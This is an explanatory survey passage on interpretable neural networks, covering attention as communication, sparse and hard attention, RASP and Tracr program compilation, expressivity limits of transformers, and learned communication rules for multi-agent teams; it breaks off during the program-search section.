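# Programmatic rules and sparse communication graphs for interpretable neural networks

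## Attention as communication between parts of a network

Programmatic rules and sparse communication graphs are two ways to build neural networks whose inner workings a person can read. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer, so nobody has written down why the trained network does what it does. Interpretability research tries to explain this.

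Much of what happens inside a neural network is communication, in which one part computes a vector (a list of numbers) and another part uses it. In a team of robots that share a trained controller, the parts are the robots, usually called agents, and they send each other messages. In a language model, the parts are positions in a text, each of which holds a token (a word or a piece of one). The communication graph records which parts receive from which others at a given step, and each edge is a link from a sender to a receiver. The graph explains very little when every part receives from every other part. A programmatic rule is a short executable expression that determines who receives from whom, such as "of the agents ahead, take the nearest". A sparse graph may have no such rule behind it, but it has few enough links left for a person to follow.

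### How a transformer moves information

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

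Each layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Only attention moves information between positions, so a communication graph for tokens comes from attention.

An attention head computes three vectors at every position by multiplying the residual stream with three learned matrices. Informally, the query $q_i$ encodes what receiver $i$ needs, the key $k_j$ encodes what sender $j$ has to offer, and the value $v_j$ is the content that travels. The head then computes

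$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query and key point in the same direction. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in the key, keeps the scores from growing as $d$ increases. The middle expression, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. $r_i$ is the weighted average of the values, and another matrix converts it into a vector that is added to the residual stream. The original transformer ran eight such heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices.

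Elhage and colleagues conclude from this algebra that queries and keys alone determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and how it writes it. A network's designer can therefore make it completely clear where a head takes information from without making it any clearer what the head takes or how it writes it.

The second is often opaque because of superposition. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features (directions in its vector space that stand for concepts) than its vectors have dimensions, by giving the features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts. One reason to expect such crowding is that, by Elhage and colleagues' count, the layers in the first half of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times more neurons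 than the residual stream has dimensions. Still, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats superposition as unproven in large language models, partly because neurons that respond to several concepts can also arise in networks that have room for one neuron per feature.

### The same formula for agents

*Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* (Inala, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies this formula to teams of agents that must reach their goals without colliding. The softmax and the square root stay the same. Each agent computes the query from its own state, and the message from agent $j$ replaces the value. The weighted sum of messages feeds the network that picks the agent's next action.

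A transformer computes each key from the sender's vector, but in Inala and colleagues' system the receiver computes the key from its own state and its noisy view of the other agent's position. The receiver can therefore decide whom to ask before any agent sends a message. In an earlier system, *TarMAC* (2018), each sender attaches a signature to its message, and the receiver compares that signature with its query. The receiver can compute the weights only after the messages arrive, which is too late to save bandwidth.

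In a graph neural network, each node collects messages from its neighbours and uses them to update itself. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows that a transformer layer is the case in which every token neighbours every other. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the same result as a theorem about the standard encoder layer. Joshi also warns that current chips run dense matrix multiplication far more efficiently than sparse message passing, so a graph with fewer links is easier to read but not necessarily faster to run.

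If twenty agents all communicate with one another, their graph has 20 × 19 = 380 directed edges. If each agent requests messages from only two others, 40 edges remain. An agent's degree is the number of its incoming and outgoing edges. Every agent has degree 38 in the full graph, and the average degree in the reduced graph is four. But if all the others request messages from the same agent, that agent sends 19 messages and receives two, giving it degree 21. For this reason, Inala and colleagues measure communication by the maximum degree rather than the total number of edges. In a 512-token text where each position receives information from itself and all earlier positions, a single attention head in a single layer has 131,328 edges.

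### Soft weights, hard weights and guarantees

Suppose an agent's scores for four possible senders are 3.56, 2.30, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 35, 10, 4 and 1, which sum to 50, so the softmax gives weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. In this soft attention, every sender has some influence because the exponential of any finite number is positive. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) points out that in image models, softmax always leaves some weight on irrelevant regions.

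Hard attention selects some senders and gives all others a weight of exactly zero. If it keeps the top two of the four senders, their weights sum to 0.90. Renormalising divides each weight by that total, giving 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 and 0.20/0.90 ≈ 0.22.

A sender with a small weight can still have a large effect, because the receiver gets the weight times the message. Suppose the four messages are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 100. The soft sum is 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.24 + 2.00 = 3.34, so the fourth sender, with a weight of only 0.02, contributes more than the other three together. A small weight limits a sender's influence only if the size of its messages is also limited. The hard sum is 1.22 whatever the fourth sender transmits, because its hard weight is zero. Inala and colleagues accordingly describe hard weights as a guarantee that parts of the input are irrelevant to the computation.

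The guarantee covers only the content of the message within a single step. The choice of sender can still depend on every agent, as when a rule picks the nearest one by comparing all their positions. Information from the fourth sender may also arrive indirectly, if that sender reached the first at an earlier step or layer. In the decoder, the half of the original transformer that generates text, information from later tokens can't arrive even indirectly. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. Since every decoder layer has the same mask, no chain of links leads from a later token to an earlier one.

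The order of gating and softmax also matters. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) multiply the softmax weights by gates of zero or one and do not renormalise. In the example, this would leave weights of 0.70 and 0.20. But the fourth sender's score still counts in the softmax total, so raising it from 0 to 3.56 would lower the first weight from 0.70 to about 0.42, even though the fourth link is shut. Renormalising over the remaining weights removes this effect.

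### Why hard choices block gradient descent, and the usual remedies

Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. This does not work for learning which two senders to select. If the third-highest score rises from 1.39 to 1.40, that sender is still excluded, so the output does not change and the slope is zero. If the score rises past 2.30, the sender enters the top two and the output jumps, so the slope is undefined at that point. Neither case shows whether including the third sender would lower the error. Objectives that count links, such as the maximum degree, have the same problem.

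Getting exact zeros is only part of the difficulty. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) replaces softmax with a function that subtracts a common threshold from all scores and clips negative results to zero, with the threshold set so that the results sum to one. On the four scores above, it gives 1, 0, 0, 0. Gradients pass through the nonzero weights as usual, but a sender whose score is well below the threshold gets no gradient here either.

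A more common remedy is to sample the choice and smooth the sampling. To pick one sender at random with probabilities $\pi_j$, one can add independent noise $g_j$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each $\log \pi_j$ and take the largest. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced "take the largest" with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

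$$y_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big((\log \pi_l + g_l)/\tau\big)} .$$

The result is a blend of the options, and gradients flow through it. As the temperature falls, the blend approaches a single choice. Without the noise, the example's largest weight rises from 0.70 to 0.91 at a temperature of 0.5 and exceeds 0.9999 at 0.1.

Annealing means lowering the temperature gradually during training. Jang and colleagues explain that lower temperatures bring the samples closer to discrete choices but make the gradients more erratic, so they start at a high temperature and stop at a small one above zero. Since no positive temperature gives exact zeros, they round to a single option at evaluation, and the network then runs on slightly different inputs from those it had in training. Their "straight-through" variant uses the discrete choice in the forward pass and the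 smooth version's gradient in the backward pass, so the gradient belongs to a different function from the one the network computes.

Inala and colleagues first train an ordinary soft-attention policy. They then search for a short program that imitates it, leading to nearly the same actions while keeping the degree of the communication graph low. The search proposes changes to a candidate program and scores the result, so the program doesn't need to be differentiable.

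The last remedy is to penalize links. An L0 penalty counts the nonzero entries, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute sizes. L1 is easy to train with, but it produces zeros by shrinking every entry, including those that should stay large. L0 doesn't shrink the entries that remain, as Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) stress in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, but a count has no useful gradient. An L1 penalty on softmax weights would have no effect, because they always sum to one.

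Louizos and colleagues attach a random gate to each entry and penalise the expected number of open gates, which is smooth because it is the sum of the gates' probabilities of being open. To let gradients pass through the gates, they draw each gate's value from a continuous distribution that extends slightly below zero and above one, then clip it to between zero and one, so a gate can be exactly zero. Draye and colleagues apply the idea to communication between tokens, using one gate for each pair and training the gates with Gumbel-softmax. They minimise the expected number of open links while keeping the model's prediction error below a set limit.

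### Circuit, ablation, faithfulness

A network with few links may still be too large to understand all at once, so researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections said to produce one behaviour, such as copying a repeated sequence. These connections, or edges, may run between heads and MLPs, or each may be a single nonzero weight, which is a much smaller unit than a link between two tokens.

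The basic test is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a part's output with zero or with its average over many inputs and sees what changes. The two replacements can give different results. In the soft example, zeroing the fourth message moves the sum from 3.34 to 1.34, so the fourth sender looks crucial. If its messages average 95, replacing the message with that average moves the sum only to 3.24, so the sender looks almost unimportant. Both results are correct, because the receiver depends on getting a large number but hardly on which large number it gets.

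Faithfulness is how far an explanation describes the computation a model performs, beyond matching its outputs. If the agents in every test stand in numerical order, the rules "ask the nearest agent ahead" and "ask the agent with the next number" fit the observed choices equally well, but at most one describes how the network chooses. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often count a circuit as faithful if it is both necessary (removing it degrades the behaviour) and sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from an altered input). In practice, they report, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Redundancy is one cause, because a network with two routes to the same answer can lose either one without any change in behaviour.

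### Three decisions for a builder

The first decision is what to constrain. One can limit which parts of the network communicate, with a rule or with gates on the links. One can limit what a receiver reads, for instance by giving an attention head access to only a few named parts of the residual stream. Or one can force most of the weights to zero. None of these constraints implies the others. For example, the messages in a graph with only 40 edges can all be uninterpretable, and a network with very few nonzero weights can still have every token attend to every other.

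Methods also differ in when they apply a constraint. Applying it during training lets the network organise its computation around it, but this requires training a model, and Barez and colleagues note that training with sparse weights takes substantially more compute than ordinary training. Applying it afterwards makes use of an existing model but seldom leaves that model unchanged. Draye and colleagues report that imposing a hard top-k selection on a trained model breaks its performance, and Inala and colleagues had to retrain their transformer after the program took over the choice of senders. The alternative is to leave the model alone and only describe it, but the interpretation then depends entirely on how faithful the description is.

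Finally, the builder has to choose whether to produce a graph, a circuit or a program. A graph shows which nodes received information from which others on a given input, but not why. A circuit identifies the parts behind one behaviour on the inputs that were tested. A program gives the reason and also applies to untested inputs. It can be a filter over nearby agents or code in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror attention. A builder can also replace the component with the program that describes it, run the model and count the errors.

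## Writing attention as a program, and what such programs can and cannot compute

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language in which a designer can specify a transformer's computation before training it. A RASP program defines which positions receive information from which others and what each position does with that information, but it contains no weights.

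Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one entry per position. Two are built in: `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. Elementwise operations such as `indices + 1` combine entries at the same position and correspond to the MLP. Only `select` and `aggregate` move information between positions. `select(keys, queries, predicate)` compares every key with every query and returns a matrix of ones and zeros, called a selector, with a row for each receiver and a column for each sender. `aggregate(selector, values)` then gives each receiver the average of the values at the positions selected in its row. Together, the two operations correspond to an attention head. In this section, an edge means a 1 in a selector.

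RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The predicate can compare only one key with one query, because an attention score depends on only two positions.

### Two programs by hand

This program reverses a string:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the string "eel", the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries are 2, 1, 0, so the selector is

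$$\text{flip} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\ 0&1&0\\ 1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row has its 1 in the third column, so the first position receives "l". The other two positions receive "e", and the output is "lee". When a row selects only one position, RASP returns that position's value without averaging, so the program works for letters as well as numbers.

The program also has to compute `length`. To do this, every position selects all positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. For "eel", the average is 1/3, and its reciprocal, 3, is the length. `flip` must come in a later layer because it uses the length, so the program needs two layers with one head each.

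A histogram program counts how often each token occurs:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

$$\text{same} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

`selector_width` counts the ones in each row, which gives 2, 2, 1. An attention head can't do this directly, because it averages and an average hides how many items went into it. Weiss and colleagues get round this by putting a start marker in front of the string and having every position select it as well. With the marker in the first column, the rows for the three letters become

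$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 1&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The head averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. An elementwise step takes the reciprocals and subtracts 1, which gives 2, 2 and 1 again. Without a marker, counting requires a second head.

Counting is also enough for sorting. Each position counts the tokens smaller than its own, which gives its token's place in the sorted order, and a second head moves the tokens there. Sorting *n* items takes on the order of *n* log *n* operations, so Weiss and colleagues conclude that transformers with sparse attention lose real expressive power. Their argument covers only heads whose number of edges grows more slowly than *n* log *n*.

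### From program to weights

A RASP program fixes how many layers and heads a network needs but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that produces the weights too. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
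```

Tracr compiles it in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph that shows which operations depend on which.
2. It lists the values each variable could take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length. With at most three tokens, the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. `is_x` becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table. The selector becomes the query and key matrices of a head, and the aggregation becomes its value and output matrices.
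4. It assigns these pieces to layers so that each comes after the pieces it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, and stacks the pieces into a model.
6. It writes out the weight matrices of a standard transformer, leaving out layer normalisation (a rescaling step that most transformers include).

The resulting residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. On the string "xacx", the first MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the dimension for `is_x`, and the attention layer after it writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into the dimension for `frac_prevs`. The model also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, because the two kinds of layer must alternate.

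Compiled heads use ordinary softmax. Selected positions get a score of 1 and unselected positions a score of 0, and Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax. An unselected position then has $e^{-100}$ times the weight of a selected one, so the result is close to hard attention, but the unselected weights are not exactly zero. A selector can leave a query with no selected positions, but softmax weights must still sum to one. The start marker therefore gets a score of 1/2, so that it receives almost all the weight when no other position is selected.

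RASP lets a programmer join selectors with "and" and "or", but a single head can't always compute the combination. Adding the scores of two selectors gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. After multiplication by 100, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the 2s, so the head computes "and" even when the program specifies "or". Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other choice of matrix computes "or" when the two selectors read separate parts of the residual stream. Tracr therefore accepts only simple selectors, so the programmer has to merge the variables beforehand, which takes more dimensions.

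### What compiled models are good for

Researchers can't easily tell whether an interpretability tool has found the algorithm that a trained network uses. With a compiled model, they can compare the tool's output with the program the model was compiled from. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues did this with an automatic method for finding circuits.

More recently, Sun and Toneva (2026) used RASP programs to check a test of whether two networks solve a task in the same way. The test, described in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, doesn't require explaining either network. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then measures whether the internal vectors of one network resemble those of the other as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six RASP transformers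 that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the numbers, and two use counting to detect duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

RASP can also serve as a plain specification. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a hand-written program for two benchmarks, COGS and ReCOGS. In both, a model translates English sentences into logical forms, including sentences that combine familiar parts in new ways. Because a word such as "liked" can play several roles, the program first gives every word a part-of-speech label and up to four verb types.

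In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a compiler for another language, which consists of condition-action rules ("if these variables have these values, write those values"). The compiler turns these rules into a modified transformer with discrete attention. They show that the language can express any computation.

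Compiled models don't look much like trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, which rules out superposition, and RASP can't express the probabilistic computation that language models use to predict the next token. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled models more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream. The model for counting "x" tokens worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also nearly perfect, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8. The compressed model stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using one dimension per position. The program therefore no longer described the model exactly, even though gradient descent had started from that program and could change only the compression. For this reason, Lindner and colleagues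 treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool.

### What a head that reads one position cannot compute

The following limits apply to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A language model that writes out intermediate steps makes many passes, which act as a kind of loop.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) studies two simple tasks. PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, and 2DYCK is the task of deciding whether brackets of two types are properly nested. Hahn's version of hard attention is stricter than RASP's because each head reads only the highest-scoring position. Hahn proved that no such transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads solves either task at every input length. The proof makes no assumptions about the activation functions,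 the size of the weights or the numerical precision.

The idea behind the proof is to fix some input bits so that the heads attend to those instead of the others. For example, a single head at the end of the string, where the symbol is always the same, always has the same query. Of all the possible bits at all positions, one has the highest score, say a 1 at position 7. If that bit is fixed at 1, the head attends to position 7 whatever the other bits are, so flipping one of them changes the parity but not the output.

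A full layer has heads at every position, and different heads attend most to different bits. Hahn shows that fixing a small fraction of the input can nevertheless draw attention away from the rest, so that every head depends on only a few free bits. After some preparation, choosing the fixed bits and their values at random achieves this with probability above zero, so a suitable choice must exist. Each output of the first layer is then a function of a few free bits, and the argument is repeated for the next layer. At the end, 90% of the bits, for example, may still be free, but the number of them that the output depends on does not grow with the input length.

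The argument fails when a few symbols can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention head can check that a string has only 1s by looking for a 0. Hard attention can also recognise nested brackets if their depth is limited. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that *D* + 1 layers are enough for brackets nested up to depth *D*, provided that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

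Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker. If all scores lie between −*A* and *A*, no position in a string of *n* symbols can have an attention weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. Hahn also assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed and that its activation functions are smooth enough to limit how much they magnify small differences. Changing one earlier symbol therefore moves the final vector by at most a constant divided by *n*. As *n* grows, the predicted probabilities for an even string and an odd string that differs from it by one symbol converge, and the model's average prediction error on PARITY approaches that of guessing.

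This limits confidence rather than accuracy, since a tiny difference in output can still give the right answer. The limit disappears if the attention scores grow with the length of the string. Multiplying them by log *n* turns $e^{s}$ into $n^{s}$, so a position whose score is 2 higher than all the others has $n^2$ times the weight of each and keeps nearly all the attention however long the string is. Hahn also notes that, for any maximum length, some transformer solves these tasks perfectly, though it needs more layers, more heads or larger weights as that maximum rises.

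### What counting adds

A RASP program can easily compute parity by counting the 1s with `selector_width` and taking the remainder after division by two, because RASP allows any elementwise operation. An MLP in a real transformer would receive something like the count divided by the input length *n*, and would have to give alternating answers to *n* + 1 closely spaced values. A fixed MLP can't do that for every *n*. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) lists arbitrary elementwise operations among three unrealistic assumptions in RASP. The others are that attention is exactly zero outside the selected positions and that a selector can use any predicate, even one that a product of a query and a key can't express.

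Their own language, C-RASP, drops all three. It can count the earlier positions where a condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". This is enough to check brackets of one type, which Hahn's hard attention can't do at unlimited depth:

```
opens(i)  = number of "(" up to position i
closes(i) = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)    = closes(i) > opens(i)
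accept if, at the last position, opens = closes
          and the number of bad positions is 0
```

On the string `())(`, `opens` is 1, 1, 1, 2 and `closes` is 0, 1, 2, 2. The totals match, but `closes` exceeds `opens` at the third position, so the program rejects the string.

Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a transformer with ordinary soft attention, for inputs of any length and without positional encodings (vectors that encode each token's position). A head that attends equally to the start marker and to all positions up to *i* computes each count divided by *i* + 1. Both sides of a comparison are divided by the same number, so the result doesn't change. No head has to pick out a single position, so softmax doesn't need to imitate hard attention. The number of layers is at most the nesting depth of the counts, which is two for the bracket program.

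C-RASP can't express parity. Yang and Chiang suspect that it also can't handle nested brackets of two types, detect two adjacent a's, or multiply integers. They compare C-RASP with an upper bound that Merrill and Sabharwal proved for transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Everything such a transformer computes can be written in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which can state that a condition holds for more than half of the positions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) notes that C-RASP lies strictly inside this logic. The logic can express both parity and multiplication, so the upper bound rules out neither, although transformers have trouble learning either.

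### What training finds

A program shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may find different ones. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of exactly the size their programs called for, on strings of up to 100 tokens. Most reached 99.5% accuracy or more, and removing a layer often lowered accuracy sharply, from an average of 99.9% to 23.1% on reversal. The size estimates were therefore good, but of eight tasks only the histogram with a start marker produced attention that fully matched the program. On reversal, the second layer behaved like `flip`, while the first favoured the last position instead of averaging over the whole string. Sorting worked with one layer fewer than the program needs, because the alphabet had only 100 symbols and the network could count how often each occurred. When Weiss and colleagues also trained the attention patterns to match the programs on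 three of the harder tasks, accuracy was at least 99%. This shows that the networks could implement those programs, although ordinary training does not favour them over other solutions.

Inputs longer than those in training are a harder test, because a shortcut that works on short strings may fail on long ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained a transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 tokens, and it was almost perfect at length 100. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

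- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts arithmetic on positions, can express the solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

The conjecture matched the experiments of Zhou and colleagues and helped them redesign tasks. Parity and addition have no short RASP-L program in their usual form. Changing the input format and having the model write out intermediate steps made short programs possible, and models trained from scratch then generalised to longer inputs on both tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe the conjecture as a prediction about behaviour and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the compiled program.

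Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalised and proved part of this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They study an idealised learner that, for each *n*, finds a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length *n*/2 and comes close to minimising a penalty on complexity, including attention between distant positions. They also assume that attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the input length, and that positional encodings are either absent or learned to work the same way wherever the input starts. If a single algorithm of a certain restricted form solves the task at every length, then beyond some *n* the learner's transformers are correct on all inputs up to length *n*. Many such tasks can be written as C-RASP programs. Intuitively, the penalty leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one is eliminated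 once the training inputs reach a length at which it fails.

Real training uses gradient descent, which doesn't search for the simplest exact fit, but C-RASP still predicts its results fairly well. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers can in theory do all the tasks Zhou and colleagues studied, yet generalisation varies greatly between them, depending on whether the task can be written in a version of C-RASP with some positional operations. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, with guarantees for growing vocabularies, again for an idealised learner. Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They often recovered short programs from small trained models when the models generalised to longer inputs, but failed to when the models did not generalise.

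The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP as a whole. The paper also discusses an apparent counterexample to the link between C-RASP and generalisation. Parity restricted to strings with at most *k* 1s has a C-RASP program for every *k*, but trained transformers fail to generalise on it even at *k* = 50.

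Their answer is to look at the size of the program. A restricted parity program has to list the permitted counts 0, 2, 4 and so on, so it grows in proportion to *k*. A program that checks whether there are more than *k* 1s needs only the number *k*, which takes about log *k* binary digits. For two fragments of C-RASP, Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's size. This bound is exponential in *k* for restricted parity but only polynomial in *k* for the threshold. In their experiments, transformers also generalised much better on the threshold. Since these are upper bounds, they don't prove that restricted parity needs so much data, but they give a designer a reason to check how fast a program grows with the quantities in the task, as well as whether a program exists.

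## Synthesising rules that tell agents whom to ask

RASP programmers already know the algorithm they want a network's weights to carry out, but designers of robot teams usually don't know in advance which robots need to hear from which others. A network can still learn to coordinate the team. Inala and colleagues train a network on the task first, then search for a short program that takes over the decision of whom each agent asks for a message. Neural networks still produce the messages and choose the actions. Inala and colleagues call this combination a neurosymbolic transformer. In this section, an edge is a link from one agent to another at a single time step.

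### The problem

Each agent knows its own state, such as its position and goal, and can see roughly where the others are. Agent $i$'s observation of agent $j$ is $o^{i,j} = x^j - x^i + \epsilon^{i,j}$, the position of $j$ relative to $i$ plus random noise, as a camera or laser scanner might supply. An agent can't see where the others are heading, so it needs messages to find out.

At every time step, each agent does three things:

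1. It applies a communication policy to its own state and observations, which gives it *K* agents to ask.
2. It receives a message from each of them. The sender computes the message from its own state and its view of the agent that asked.
3. It combines the messages with its own state and chooses an action.

All agents use the same policy. Training can draw on information about the whole team, but afterwards each agent has only its own state, its observations and the messages it receives. The policy should maximise

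$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max_i \deg(i; c_t)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below one. The second term adds up, over all steps, the highest degree of any agent in the communication graph $c_t$. The constant $\lambda$ determines how much reward the designer would give up to lower this sum.

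Gradient descent can't optimise a maximum degree. An alternative is to treat each request as an action and choose it by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), but the search space is very large. An agent in a team of 20 has $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, possible sets of agents to ask, and the team has $2^{380}$ possible graphs. When Inala and colleagues tried this approach, the version with the lowest loss had a very high degree, and the version with the lowest degree had a very high loss. Their own method therefore first learns to act and then deals with the graph.

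### Training the oracle

The first stage trains a transformer with soft attention to maximise the reward, without the communication penalty. In these tasks the physics and the reward are known, differentiable functions, so gradients can pass through the simulation to the policy. Other tasks would need a different reinforcement learning algorithm, but the later stages would stay the same.

The trained policy is called the oracle because the search for a program treats the policy's actions as correct. The policy doesn't have to be optimal, and the search can't detect whether it is.

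### The rule language

A program consists of *K* rules, each of which selects one agent to ask. To apply a rule, agent *i* makes a list `l` with one entry for each agent it might ask. The rule must take one of two forms:

```
R ::= argmax(map(F, filter(B, l)))  |  random(filter(B, l))
B ::= β·φ >= 0  |  B and B  |  B or B
F ::= β·φ
```

Here `φ` is a list of features of the asking agent's state and its observation of the other agent, such as the distance between them. `β` is a list of weights that the search finds. `filter` keeps the agents that satisfy condition `B`. `map` gives each remaining agent a score, and `argmax` returns the agent with the highest score. `random` instead picks one of the remaining agents uniformly at random.

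The paper's main example has two groups of agents that start on opposite sides of a field and have to swap sides without colliding. The search found this program, in which `d` is the distance to the other agent and `angle` is its direction in radians:

```
rule 1: argmax(map(-d, filter(angle >= -1.85, l)))
rule 2: random(filter(d >= 3.41, l))
```

Rule 1 tells an agent to ask the nearest agent whose direction is at least −1.85 radians. The minus sign gives the nearest agent the highest score. Rule 2 tells an agent to ask any agent at least 3.41 away.

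Suppose an agent sees five others:

| Agent | Distance | Direction | Passes rule 1's filter | Passes rule 2's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | −130° | no | no |
| C | 1.1 | 40° | yes | no |
| D | 1.9 | −60° | yes | no |
| E | 6.0 | 5° | yes | yes |
| F | 6.8 | −3° | yes | yes |

The limit of −1.85 radians is about −106°, so rule 1 drops B, although B is the closest. The remaining scores are −1.1, −1.9, −6.0 and −6.8, and rule 1 selects C. Rule 2 selects E or F, each with probability one half. The agent therefore has two incoming edges, one from C and one from E or F.

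Rule 1 can't be written as a test on one agent at a time, because whether C is the nearest depends on where the others are. Inala and colleagues therefore use operations on lists instead of an ordinary decision tree or list of if-then rules.

### Why some rules choose at random

Suppose groups A and B have ten agents each, and each agent in A needs to hear from any one agent in B. All agents use the same program, and those in A are close together and make similar observations. A deterministic rule may therefore lead all ten to choose the same agent in B, which then has to send ten messages.

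If each agent in group A picks a member of group B at random, the busiest member receives about 2.7 requests on average. It receives two in about 40% of cases, three in 48% and four or more in 13%. A central planner could reduce this to one, but only by coordinating the agents' choices, which would itself require communication. The advantage of random choice grows with the size of the groups. With 100 agents in each, a deterministic rule can send all 100 requests to one member, while under random choice the busiest member receives about 4.2 on average.

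Pairing agents by identity number, so that agent 3 in group A always asks agent 3 in group B, would also work, but the rule language doesn't allow it because its features describe only states and observations. According to Inala and colleagues, random choice also lets an agent replace a broken link with another one picked at random.

### Searching for the program

The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a large space by random steps. It keeps one current program, makes a small change to it, such as altering one weight, and scores the result. In the standard version, the search always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, with a probability that shrinks as the drop grows. Accepting some bad changes keeps it from getting stuck on a mediocre program that no single small change would improve.

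The score is a substitute for the original objective:

$$\tilde J(P) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \lVert a_t - a_t^P \rVert_1\Big] - \tilde\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max_i \deg(i; c_t^P)\Big].$$

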